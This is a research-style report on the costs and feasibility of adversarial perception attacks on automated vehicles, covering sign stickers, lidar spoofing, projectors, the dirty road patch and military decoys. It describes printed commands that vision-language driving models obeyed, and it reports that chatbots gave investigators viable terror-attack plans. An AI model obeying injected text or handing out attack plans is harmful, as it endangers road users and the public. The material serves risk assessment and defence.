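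Failures like these are more useful than sabotage to an opponent who wants tighter regulation. A secret perception attack could produce another failure, but its discovery would help the company, as the discovery of a rival's sabotage would, and would cast doubt on the critics' other examples. A perception attack makes more sense for a protester who wants to show that the cars are easy to fool, because burning one doesn't prove that. He would then have to show the public exactly what he did, which puts him in the same position as other publicity seekers.

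### Publicity seekers

Showing that a car can be fooled may bring researchers a publication, security companies new customers, campaigners support for a law, and video makers advertising revenue. These groups carried out most of the known perception attacks.

Video makers have unusually low costs because they can use their own car on a closed road. Nobody removes the attack before it works, the expected penalty is close to zero, and they can keep trying. A 10% success rate would ruin most fraudsters, but a video maker needs only one good take.

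The best-known example is a March 2025 video, *Can You Fool a Self Driving Car?*, by Mark Rober, whose YouTube channel had more than 60 million subscribers at the time. In it, a Tesla Model Y using Autopilot, the company's basic driver-assistance system, drove through a painted foam wall at 40 mph, according to ZME Science. A Lexus with lidar stopped, because lidar measures the distance to a surface whatever is painted on it, while a camera-based system has to infer from the image that a surface is there.

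The wall was the last of six tests. The Car Guide's *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* reports that the Tesla coped with blinding lights but not with fog or heavy rain, while the Lexus avoided a collision every time. So the Tesla also failed in two conditions that can occur without an attacker, although Rober had to simulate them.

Tesla's supporters criticized the video almost immediately. Some complained that Rober had not used Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced system, Sportskeeda reports. That does limit what the test showed. Another video maker, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the test with Full Self-Driving on. A Model Y with older hardware did not react to the wall, but a Cybertruck with newer hardware and software stopped for it.

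Other critics accused Rober of faking the crash, because Autopilot seemed to switch off just before the impact. Rober released raw footage. According to NDTV, he said he didn't know why the system had disengaged "17 frames before hitting the wall", but that his feet had not been touching either pedal. Some simple arithmetic helps here. If the footage ran at 30 frames per second, 17 frames is 0.57 seconds. At 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) the car travels about 10 metres in that time. Even hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, would need

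17.9² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 20 metres

to stop it. So whatever caused the switch-off, the car was already too close to avoid the wall.

Critics also alleged that Rober had hidden ties to a lidar company. A sponsor could influence which tests a video maker chooses, and a painted wall seems to favour lidar about as much as any test could. That is a good reason not to treat the video as a fair comparison of the two technologies, but the Tesla still hit the wall.

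The wall would be close to useless as an attack on strangers, because it has to stretch across the road, an attentive driver would probably notice something odd, and someone would soon take it down. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes the test as a hazard instead of an incident because the car damaged only a test object. Rober got his publicity without endangering anyone else.

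He could do this because anyone can buy a Tesla. Waymo doesn't sell its robotaxis, so someone who wants a video of one being fooled has to use a car that is in service, as the cone protesters did. Some publicity seekers therefore have a reason to attack on public roads, where they face most of the problems that a closed track avoids. They have to fool an unfamiliar system in few attempts, other people may get hurt, and the video is evidence against them. A university researcher would also struggle to get ethics approval for such an experiment.

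Publicity seekers can help other attackers, because they pay to develop an attack and then publish it. But the manufacturer learns about it too, and the results may go out of date quickly. In 2020 the security company McAfee showed that a strip of tape on a speed-limit sign could make 2016 Teslas speed up, but a newer version of the camera system already read the taped sign correctly.

### Terrorists

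Security agencies have worried about terrorists and automated vehicles for more than a decade, though mostly not about perception attacks. Government Technology's *FBI Says Autonomous Vehicles Could Be Lethal Weapons* (2014) describes an FBI warning that people could hack fully automated cars and use them to kill. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Future Environment Net Assessment Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) lists attacks on many vehicles at once among the risks of connecting cars to outside networks. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Black, 2018) relays a security company's claim to have "concrete evidence" that ISIS was considering replacing suicide bombers with self-driving cars.

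These warnings concern an attacker who controls the vehicle because he owns it or has hacked into it. Someone who fools the perception of a passing car doesn't control it. He may cause one mistake, but he can't ensure that it kills anyone.

In a 2021 assessment, the United Nations' counter-terrorism centre (UNCCT) and crime research institute (UNICRI) found no clear evidence that terrorist organisations had used AI directly. They did find signs of interest in automated cars, including a 2016 video, apparently from ISIS, of a crude remote-controlled car, and British prosecutors' allegation in 2018 that two ISIS supporters planned to use a driverless car in attacks. These plans did not materialise. UNCCT and UNICRI also mention a suggestion that terrorists could use self-driving cars to cause serious accidents or block roads, but they expect the cars' safety features, which brake or steer to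 avoid hitting people, to frustrate such plots.

The 2021 finding about AI use is now out of date. For *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, who told her they began using AI years ago. The group has used it in combat as well as everyday operations. Juelich also cites a November 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from four leading chatbots. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning easier, but does not expect it to transform terrorism overnight.

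AI assistance could make a perception attack more feasible for a group without its own machine-learning specialists. But the group would still need to test the attack on the right kind of vehicle, and the vehicle's mistake would have to end in a serious crash. Many crashes injure nobody, and the operator could suspend service after the first suspicious one.

Ordinary violence involves far less uncertainty than a perception attack. R Street Institute's *Autonomous cars could stop vehicle-ramming terrorism* quotes the FBI as saying that attacking people with an ordinary vehicle takes "minimal prior training or experience". In the same article, the policy analyst Caleb Watney argues that a self-driving car would make such an attack harder. A perception attack adds another difficulty, because the terrorist doesn't control the car.

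Terrorists usually want credit for an attack as well as casualties. If a robotaxi crashes after misreading a sign, most people will assume that the software failed. A group could claim responsibility later, but it might have to prove the claim, and by then the public would have spent days blaming the manufacturer. That outcome might suit an attacker who wanted only to damage the manufacturer, but it is much less useful to a group that wants to be feared.

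The main reason terrorists might choose a perception attack is that they need not risk their own lives. ISIS's reported interest in self-driving cars suggests that at least some terrorists value this, and an attacker who left something by the road could be far away when it worked. Invisible tampering might also frighten people more than the number of casualties would justify. But terrorists can attack from a distance in other ways, such as with drones. In 2021 UNCCT and UNICRI described terrorist use of drones as still rare and rather unsophisticated, but they saw growing interest, which they attributed to drones being affordable, convenient and commercially available. A group can also buy a drone and practise with it, which it can't do with a Waymo. No terrorist group appears to have tried a perception attack on a road vehicle.

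### Militaries

Armies have long tried to deceive their enemies, and in the Second World War the US Army had a unit equipped with inflatable tanks. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses such as camouflage and decoys. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming legal protection, for example by pretending to be a civilian, but a soldier may mislead an enemy's uncrewed vehicle or missile about what is in front of it.

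No court will punish the people who set up the deception, though the enemy may still shoot at them, so the expected penalty drops out of the attacker's sum. One success can also be extremely valuable. A bomber is worth at least tens of millions of dollars, and Russia cannot simply replace a Tu-95 because it no longer builds them.

Since 2023 Russia has been protecting some of these bombers with car tyres. Satellite images from August that year showed tyres on the wings and body of a Tu-95 at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. By October 2024 bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024).

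The likely purpose is to confuse missiles. Some missiles that Ukraine uses, including Storm Shadow, carry an infrared camera and compare its view near the end of the flight with stored images of possible targets. Tyres alter the appearance of the aircraft, so the comparison may fail. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats this explanation as confirmed by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. But she only gave tyres on a plane's wings as an example of something that makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. She did not say whether or how she knew what Russia intended.

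The tyres appeared at around the time that Ukraine began using missiles with imaging seekers. The War Zone points out that there had been no sign of them when Ukraine was repeatedly attacking Engels-2 with crude drones, which counts against some observers' view that they were there to shield the aircraft from small explosions. In the same period, the Black Sea Fleet repainted some of its warships, apparently to break up their outlines. Russia has also painted the silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac. In the terms used for perception attacks, the tyres are a hiding attack and the silhouettes are an appearing attack.

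There is much less evidence that the tyres work. No public source seems to have documented a missile that missed because of them. In June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from lorries near several air bases and hit a number of bombers, and its footage showed tyres on some of the Tu-95s. People steered the drones by video, with software as a backup, and a person can still recognise a bomber covered in tyres. A sticker aimed at a driver-assistance system has the same weakness, because the driver may see what the software misses.

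Russia doesn't need the tyres to work very often, because they cost almost nothing and nobody has to understand the missile's software to put them there. The tyres can also force the other side to do expensive work. Moore argued that an army might spend six months retraining its models to recognise planes with tyres, and the enemy could then put something else on the wings the next day. More convincing decoys are harder to make. General David Allvin, the US Air Force's chief of staff at the time, said that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, because advanced algorithms would filter it out unless it also gave off the right signals and had normal activity around it.

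The United States has funded research on the same problem through DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. When DARPA (2019) introduced its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), it used a civilian example, in which changes to a stop sign made a model read it as a 45 mph speed limit. GARD was meant to produce defences against broad classes of attack, because existing defences tended to work only against the specific attack they were designed for.

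GARD wound down in fiscal 2024, when the Pentagon requested $10 million for it. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against digital noise and physical attacks, and that DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024). The public results listed in DARPA's *GARD* are mostly resources for other researchers, such as a platform for testing defences and a set of images of physical patches. They are useful, but a commander couldn't use them to determine whether a particular drone is safe from deception.

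DARPA's next programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is meant to answer that question. It pays for a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The team will test automated ground vehicles and aircraft under battlefield conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that earlier demonstrations were mostly done in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could examine the model. SABER's conditions are meant to be closer to a real attacker's. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a set of answers for bidders, requires the red team to consider several sensors at once and allows for varying levels of knowledge about the target.

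SABER has no published results yet. In February 2026 BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract, listed in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), and Lockheed Martin received one for $4.7 million, according to BidPulsar. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, over 300 times the roughly $39,000 per incident in the alleged New York insurance fraud. However, this total is not the price of one attack, because the money also pays for evaluation tools and exercises.

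Despite the academic demonstrations, DARPA's *SABER* calls the attacks "theoretical" and says they "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Russia's tyres may be an exception, but without any record of how missiles responded, they are evidence only of an attempt. If an agency with DARPA's resources considers the danger to military systems largely unknown, estimates of the danger to commercial cars deserve at least as much caution.

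Very little of the military case for deception applies to civilian roads. Russia puts the tyres on its own aircraft at its own bases, such as Engels-2, where Ukraine can't send someone to remove them and they can stay for as long as Russia likes. A roadside attacker usually has to alter something that belongs to someone else, and anyone who notices can undo the change. Waymo, for example, can send someone to look at a junction where its cars keep stopping.

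A missile has a few seconds to identify its target and cannot stop to look again, whereas a robotaxi approaching a junction has several kinds of sensor, a stored map and many successive images, and can slow down if the scene makes no sense. This makes a dangerous error less likely, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to stop the car than to crash it.

A government at war might also want to disrupt its enemy's civilian traffic. It would need agents on the ground to plant perception attacks, but could affect far more vehicles at once through remote access to those its own manufacturers had built. The military research most likely to matter on ordinary roads is what anyone can download. Researchers need attacks to test defences, so GARD's free software and patch images could also save an attacker some work, but they would not give him a copy of the model inside a commercial robotaxi.

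## What it costs to craft a working attack

Free attack software such as GARD's saves an attacker some programming, but the attacker still has to buy materials, learn how the target responds and test the attack on a real vehicle. The materials usually cost very little. Most of the cost comes from acquiring knowledge, getting access to the target and testing, and published prices tend not to include these.

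### Materials

*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015), by Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, gives the best-known price for a perception attack, about $60. They used off-the-shelf parts costing less than that to attack a driver-assistance camera and a lidar. The lidar parts included a $43.25 laser and a 65-cent light detector. They sent false laser echoes that made the lidar report walls that did not exist, at distances they could adjust. The lidar's software classed these walls as large unknown objects, and sometimes as cars.

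The $60 doesn't include the two pulse generators and the oscilloscope that the researchers also used, which a fraudster, unlike a university laboratory, probably doesn't already own. Neither sensor was controlling a vehicle, and the real wall they copied stood one metre from the lidar. The lidar's tracking software also identified one false wall as three new objects in less than half a second, and a driving system might discard something so unstable.

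Attacks on signs need only paper or stickers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) printed all their patterns but had to borrow or rent four cars to test them. Other recent experiments avoid that expense by using very small vehicles. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports that projected false objects caused large steering errors on two low-cost robot cars, and JackZebra's physical test used a toy-sized car and a phone.

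Printed words may be even easier to design. Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text and can therefore respond to written instructions as well as to signs. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put printed commands in view of such models, including one that controlled a small robotic car, and the models often followed them. Anyone can write a command, whereas designing a sticker pattern requires an optimisation program. But a commercial car may contain nothing that would act on a written command, so this result matters mainly for cars that carmakers might build around such models.

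| Source | Target | Cost or equipment | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues, 2015 | One camera, one lidar | Parts under $60, plus laboratory instruments | Laboratory, sensors not driving a vehicle |
| Shah and Nagaraja, 2019 | Driverless couriers | About £9,000 per jamming unit | Estimate for a simulation |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Sign recognition in four commercial cars | Printed signs, borrowed or rented cars, over two hours of testing per car | Car park roof, 5 mph |
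| Burbano and colleagues, 2025 | Vision-language models | Printed commands | Simulation and a small robotic car |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | Two research driving models | A phone as the screen in the physical test | Simulator and a toy-sized car |
| *Experimental Evaluation*, 2026 | Two small robot cars | Low-cost hobby vehicles | Runs of 13 seconds |

The only two prices in the table differ by a factor of more than 100, and neither includes anybody's wages.

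### Tests on four commercial cars

An attacker who lacks the target model has to develop the pattern on a substitute, called a surrogate, and hope that the attack also works on the target. Wang and colleagues measured how often it does on four commercial cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

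Wang and colleagues chose three published hiding attacks that had already transferred from one model to another in outdoor tests. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted those teams. They made a version of each attack on each of two surrogate models, which came from widely used families of detection models. The six versions and five functions gave 30 combinations.

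The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A researcher drove each car at 5 mph towards a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from about 50 metres away, three times for every combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would have needed it. Without an attack, every car displayed the sign every time.

| Function | Combinations that worked |
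|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models. But the two worked in all three runs, and the car they fooled came from a major brand.

The earlier literature would have done little to help an attacker predict which attacks would work. The attack with the best record had transferred 89.8% of the time in its own paper and had also fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all five functions here. One of the successful attacks had previously transferred only 18.9% of the time. Each of the two successful attacks worked with only one of the two surrogates, and that surrogate was different for each attack.

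The two success rates measure slightly different things. The earlier papers mostly counted errors in individual images, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign. They also checked only what the car displayed, so a success doesn't mean the car would have driven through the junction.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This looks too high, because they tested only four cars but counted all sales by five brands. The fifth brand comes from an untested model that they added to their published list to keep the tested cars anonymous. They also assume that every model from a brand recognises signs in the same way.

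### How cars remember signs

The success rate may be low partly because many cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it. To test this, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there. Ordinary tracking between images usually lasts about three seconds at most, so these cars were evidently storing the sign and its position.

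This makes hiding attacks harder, because a car that detects the sign even briefly will store it. Suppose a sticker fails throughout the first half of the approach and works throughout the second half. It hides the sign in 50% of the images, but Wang and colleagues point out that its real success rate is 0%, because the car stored the sign before the sticker began to work. A fake sign that worked in the same 50% of images would have a success rate of 100%, since the car needs to detect it only once.

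More generally, suppose the car has *m* separate chances to store a sign, and the attack has probability *x* of fooling it on each one. If the chances are independent, then

hiding succeeds with probability x^m

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m

With five chances and a success rate *x* of 50% per chance, a hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and an appearing attack about 97%. Even when *x* is 90%, the hiding attack succeeds only about 59% of the time.

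The number of chances depends on the car's speed:

m = d ÷ (v × t)

Here *d* is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the time it needs to store the sign. A slower car has more chances to detect the sign, because it takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than four seconds at 30 mph. The rooftop tests therefore gave the cars about six times as many chances as they would get in ordinary traffic, and some attacks that failed on the roof might do better on a road.

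Wang and colleagues used a version of this calculation to reassess the three hiding attacks in white-box conditions. The attacks' success rates fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. On six other downloadable models, their average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. An appearing attack by one of the three teams had an estimated success rate of 64.2% on the same six models, compared with 12.4% for that team's hiding attack. They did not try appearing attacks on the commercial cars, so there is no comparable measurement to check these estimates against.

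Memory cannot explain all the failures, though. Car 1, the one that did not remember signs, still resisted all six attacks. Car 2 did remember them and was the only car that any attack fooled. The formulas also assume that each chance is independent of the others, which is doubtful. A pattern that exploits a weakness in a particular model probably works at most distances or at hardly any, which would explain how two attacks could succeed in every run against a car with a memory.

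### What testing costs

If the trials were independent, an attacker with a 6.67% success rate would need to try about 15 combinations per success on average (1 ÷ 0.0667). Trying 15 combinations would give him a 64% chance of at least one success, and he would need to try 34 for a 90% chance.

Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each, or roughly ten minutes per sign. At that rate, testing fifteen combinations would take about two and a half hours, on a car that anyone can hire for a day.

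But the average of 15 combinations per success doesn't describe any attacker's prospects, because the trials are not independent: both successes involved the same function of the same car. Someone attacking Car 2's stop-sign recognition would have needed about three combinations per success, while someone attacking any of the other four functions would have had no success after six and no reason to expect one from the fifteenth or the fiftieth.

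An attacker who doesn't mind which car he fools can therefore hire several models and use whichever one fails. This suits a video maker, who needs only one car. A fraudster could do the same, but then only vehicles with that weakness would count towards his exposure, and their owners might not have the large insurance policies he wants. An attacker who needs to fool a particular vehicle may never find a pattern that works.

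In a hypothetical case, two engineers spend three months rebuilding published attacks, at $10,000 a month each, for $60,000. Hiring cars and a private site costs another $3,000 and printing costs $200, bringing the total to $63,200, of which materials make up about 0.3%. The attacker would need two successful claims to recover that total if each paid $39,000, the average loss per incident in the alleged New York ride-hailing fraud.

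A robotaxi is much harder to test. Nobody can hire a Waymo and take it to a private roof, so the attacker would have to alter a sign on a public road and ride past it as a passenger. The fares are affordable, since testing 15 combinations three times each would take 45 rides, or $900 at an assumed $20 a ride. But the car's cameras would record every altered sign, and the company would have his account details. He would also learn little from a failure, since a car that stops may have detected the sign or may have had it on its map.

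The attacker could avoid most of this testing if he had a copy of the target model. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) describe an attacker who buys a spare control unit on the parts market and works on it in a laboratory for as long as he likes. They mention one published attack in which copying a car component's complete software took about three days. In 2023, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin gained full access to the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot, reportedly with about €600 of equipment.

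After getting into the computer, the attacker must still find the driving model and get it to run outside the car. If he can do that, he can try thousands of patterns on his own computer before he prints one. He would have much more trouble finding a unit from a Waymo.

### How the car industry scores an attacker's effort

Carmakers have a method for scoring several of these requirements on one scale. ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, includes an example in which analysts score an attack on five factors and add up the points. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) explains what each factor covers, and Breier and Hou list the points.

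| Factor | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Finding the weakness and carrying out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | The attacker's skill and experience | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | How closely the maker guards the necessary information | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
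| Window of opportunity | The kind and length of access needed | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | The tools needed | Standard 0, specialised 4, made to order 7, several made to order 9 |

An attack that takes more effort scores more points and gets a lower attack feasibility rating. A total of 0–13 is High, 14–19 is Medium, 20–24 is Low, and 25 or more is Very low. Analysts then combine this rating with the severity of the possible harm to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

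The point values are partly a matter of convention. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe an older scheme from a European project called EVITA, which gives 10 points instead of 17 for an attack that takes up to six months. If the other factors add up to 8, the total drops from 25 to 18, and the rating under the newer standard would change from Very low to Medium.

Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, scored dozens of published attacks on cameras. One of them used a projector to cast false images into a vehicle's surroundings. They gave it no points for knowledge, because it was a black-box attack, and 4 for specialised equipment. For window of opportunity they used the distance between attacker and vehicle, and an attack that works from tens of metres away scores nothing. The attack needed an expert, which added 6:

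0 + 4 + 0 + 6 = 10

That is High feasibility. Since they also rated the possible harm as severe, the attack received the maximum risk value of 5.

That sum has only four numbers because Kühr and colleagues left out elapsed time, which they thought would be misleading for attacks that exploit the camera's hardware. If the attack took a month to develop, the total would be 14 and the rating Medium, and the risk on their scale would drop from 5 to 4. If it took six months, the total would be 27 and the rating Very low, and the risk would drop to 1.

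Leaving out time also makes black-box attacks in general look easier. An attacker who doesn't know the model has to experiment instead, but this version of the method adds no points for the missing knowledge or the months of experiments. A white-box attack gets 11 points for knowledge alone. This probably helps explain why the projector attack was rated such a high risk, while four of the six attacks that used printed images, stickers or solid objects were rated low risk.

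One of those four was a sticker attack that Wang and colleagues also tested. Kühr and colleagues counted it as white-box and rated its feasibility Low. Wang and colleagues built it on a surrogate model, without any knowledge of the car's own, and it hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs. Without the 11 points for knowledge, the rating would rise from Low to High. But the attack never worked on the other four functions, so neither rating would be right for every car.

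Stickers received a more worrying assessment in 2026. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) gave ratings of Medium feasibility and High risk to both a specially made object placed in a scene and a sticker that makes a perception model take a vehicle for empty road. They did not add up points, and they acknowledge that the ratings rest on their own judgement, so the ratings are not evidence that such attacks became easier between 2024 and 2026. They say they chose Medium because the attacker needs physical access or has to get close, which has more to do with placing an attack than with crafting one.

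Breier and Hou criticise the scoring method itself, although they write about attacks on a car's electronics rather than its perception. The first person to attack a component may need months, while someone who follows a published procedure needs only the same equipment. In one of their examples, the same attack could receive any of the four ratings, depending on what was already public and how much access the attacker had. They note that smart card certification scores the effort of devising an attack separately from that of repeating it, a distinction ISO/SAE 21434 does not make. The distinction would be useful for perception attacks, because an attacker has to craft the attack only once.

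Another criticism is that the five factors leave out how easily someone might detect the attack. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) simulates an intruder who feeds false position readings into a car's internal network. The car left its lane, but the best of seven monitoring systems flagged only 2.4% of the readings. Four cruder attacks triggered alarms on 66–100% of readings. The usual method gives all five attacks the maximum risk value of 5.

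They propose multiplying the score by the share of the attack that the best monitor misses. The stealthy attack then scores 4.91 and the four crude ones between 1.00 and 2.35. A similar adjustment would make sense for roadside attacks, because a conspicuous one may not last long enough to affect many vehicles. But the "monitors" would include drivers, passers-by and the operator's staff, whose alertness is much harder to measure.

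### Whether AI can supply the missing expertise

AI could reduce two of the five factors, expertise and elapsed time. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, examine this for ordinary software attacks. They calculate an attack's value as follows:

value = profit per exploit × number affected − cost of finding the weakness and developing the exploit

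This calculation leaves out the attacker's placement costs and any punishment. Carlini and colleagues argue that large language models reduce the cost of developing an attack, so that criminals can profitably target products with thousands of users instead of millions. If the same were true of perception attacks, a small fleet or an unpopular car model would lose some of the protection it gets from having too few vehicles to be worth attacking.

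The experiments involved only software. In one, a language model searched half a million emails for passwords and found over 600, with more than 95% precision. A conventional tool found about half as many, with precision just below 70%. The language model cost $60–100 to run and the conventional tool $1.50, but the price of language models was falling quickly. A small model from OpenAI was already more precise than the original GPT-4 was at launch, for a hundredth of the price.

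AI agents now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and rebuilding a published attack is largely a job of this kind. An agent can read the paper, write the code, run it on a downloaded model and compare the result with the published success rate. In May 2025 Carlini and colleagues judged that language models were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses, but that judgement is out of date. Developers try to stop their models from helping criminals, but a determined user can probably often get around this, since four chatbots gave US government investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks.

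AI would make a large difference to the industry's scores. Take the projector attack again, and suppose that it originally needed an expert and six months, for a total of 27 points. If AI allowed a merely proficient attacker to finish in a month, the sum would be

0 + 4 + 0 + 3 + 4 = 11

and the rating would go from Very low to High. These skill levels and times are assumptions, but they show how quickly a rating could become obsolete.

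Testing an attack on a real car takes more work than testing one in software. Carlini and colleagues argue that the unreliability of language models matters little to a criminal, because if 10% of attempts fail, he loses only about 10% of the value. That works for software, where a program can make thousands of attempts for very little money. On the car park roof, 84 of 90 runs failed, and each one required somebody to drive past the sign and circle back. Somebody also had to take down each sign and put up the next. An AI agent can suggest which pattern to try next, but it can't speed up the driving.

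An AI agent would help the attacker much more if he had a copy of the car's model, because the agent could then run most of the tests on a computer. It might also help him extract the model, since that is partly a software problem. Without a copy, he could let the agent experiment in a simulator, but he would only learn how to fool whatever model he had put in it.

Suppose AI cut the engineers' work in the invented budget above from six person-months to one. Labour would cost $10,000 instead of $60,000. The cars, site and printing would still cost $3,200, so the total would fall from $63,200 to $13,200, which a single $39,000 insurance payout would more than cover. The fraudster would still need to find a vehicle that the attack fools and whose owner is worth suing.

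## What it costs to place an attack and how many vehicles meet it

An attack has no effect until somebody puts it where the target vehicles will pass. Placing a sticker may take a few moments, while an attack on lane detection may require covering an area the size of a tennis court on a road that traffic is using. The industry's window-of-opportunity score reflects some of this difficulty, but it doesn't measure how many vehicles meet the attack afterwards. That number matters because even a well-placed attack wastes money if hardly any target vehicles pass it.

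### Objects, light and displays

Researchers have put attacks in front of vehicles in three main ways, with very different demands on the attacker's time.

| | Fixed object (sticker, patch, sign) | Projected or emitted light | Display on a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | One visit, longer for a large object | Someone to aim and power the equipment | A driver for the whole attack |
| Visibility | In view of everyone until it goes | Projections fade in daylight; the equipment is there to find | In view of the victim's cameras throughout |
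| Time on site | Moments for a sticker, minutes for a road patch | As long as the attack runs, unless the attacker leaves the equipment behind | As long as the attack runs |
| Range | Any vehicle that can see it | Tens of metres in one published projector attack | The vehicle behind |
| Lifetime | Until someone removes it or it wears out | Until the light goes off | One trip |

Of the three, only a fixed object reliably keeps working at no further cost after the attacker leaves. Light equipment can also run unattended, but the attacker may lose it, which would usually cost far more than losing a sticker. A screen on a car, as in JackZebra, needs a driver for each new victim, so the attacker pays the placement cost again each time.

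### The dirty road patch

A fixed object can be hard to place. The early version of the dirty road patch by Sato and colleagues measured 3.6 by 36 metres and took up the full width of a live highway lane where cars were travelling at 45 to 78 mph.

The patch is this big because it has to fool the lane-centering system in one image after another while the car's position keeps changing, and at 78 mph a car crosses 36 metres in about a second. The system under attack, OpenPilot, draws a curve along each lane line it detects and steers for the middle. Smudges on the patch bend those curves, and the car follows. But OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can change. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) calculates that fooling it in a single image moves the car by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph. The car has to move 735 millimetres to leave a highway lane.

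They tested the method on 40 ten-second clips of real driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads, with one attack to the left and one to the right per clip. Software added the patch to the recorded images and worked out where the car would have gone. An attack counted as a success if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, roughly the time a driver needs to react. At least 97.5% of the 80 attacks succeeded, taking about 0.9 seconds on average. These patches were 5.4 metres wide and 24–36 metres long.

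Success fell with patch length, from 100% at 36 metres to 91% at 24, 83% at 18 and 66% at 12. The researchers also tried simply drawing a false lane line in the best position they could find, which worked in 54% of cases at 36 metres but only 2.5% at 12. So on a long enough stretch of road, an attacker can get much of the effect without any machine learning. Expertise in it mainly makes a smaller patch possible.

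Sato and colleagues did not lay a full-sized patch on a road, because they had no private track and OpenPilot would not engage below 28 mph. They tested parts of the attack separately. A printed road at one-twelfth scale showed that the pattern still works when printed and under different lighting. In simulation, the car hit a barrier or a truck every time, though the patch was 70 metres long. They also fed false lane data directly into OpenPilot on a real Toyota Camry, which hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs without triggering its automatic emergency braking. These results make the danger believable, but the placement cost is still an estimate, and the tests did not show how long the pattern would last under tyres and rain.

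Placing the patch was the hard part because people would have to work in a traffic lane, in full view, with something as large as a singles tennis court. The attacker also computes the patch from a recording made on that stretch of road with the target system, and so has to repeat some of the work of making it at every new site.

In the later paper *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle*, Sato, Shen and colleagues reduced the labour by dividing the area into 15 pieces, each 1.8 by 7.2 metres, and leaving some out.

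| Pieces | Area covered | Simulated success | Placement time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 194 m² | 100% | – |
| 12 | 156 m² | 98.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 104 m² | 93.8% | 47% |
| 6 | 78 m² | 76.3% | 60% |

They estimate that placing eight pieces would block the road for one or two minutes in total. That estimate comes from videos of ordinary adhesive road patches, and putting an exact pattern in an exact position would probably take longer. The eight pieces would cover about 100 square metres.

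In an online survey of 100 drivers, fewer than a quarter said they would take over the steering before the patch took effect, even with the most conspicuous pattern. With the two fainter patterns, the drivers who still had time to react were about as relaxed as they were about a plain patch. But the survey used still images of a single rectangle, not the separate pieces. Its respondents were also motorists rather than road maintenance crews, who may well know which patches they laid.

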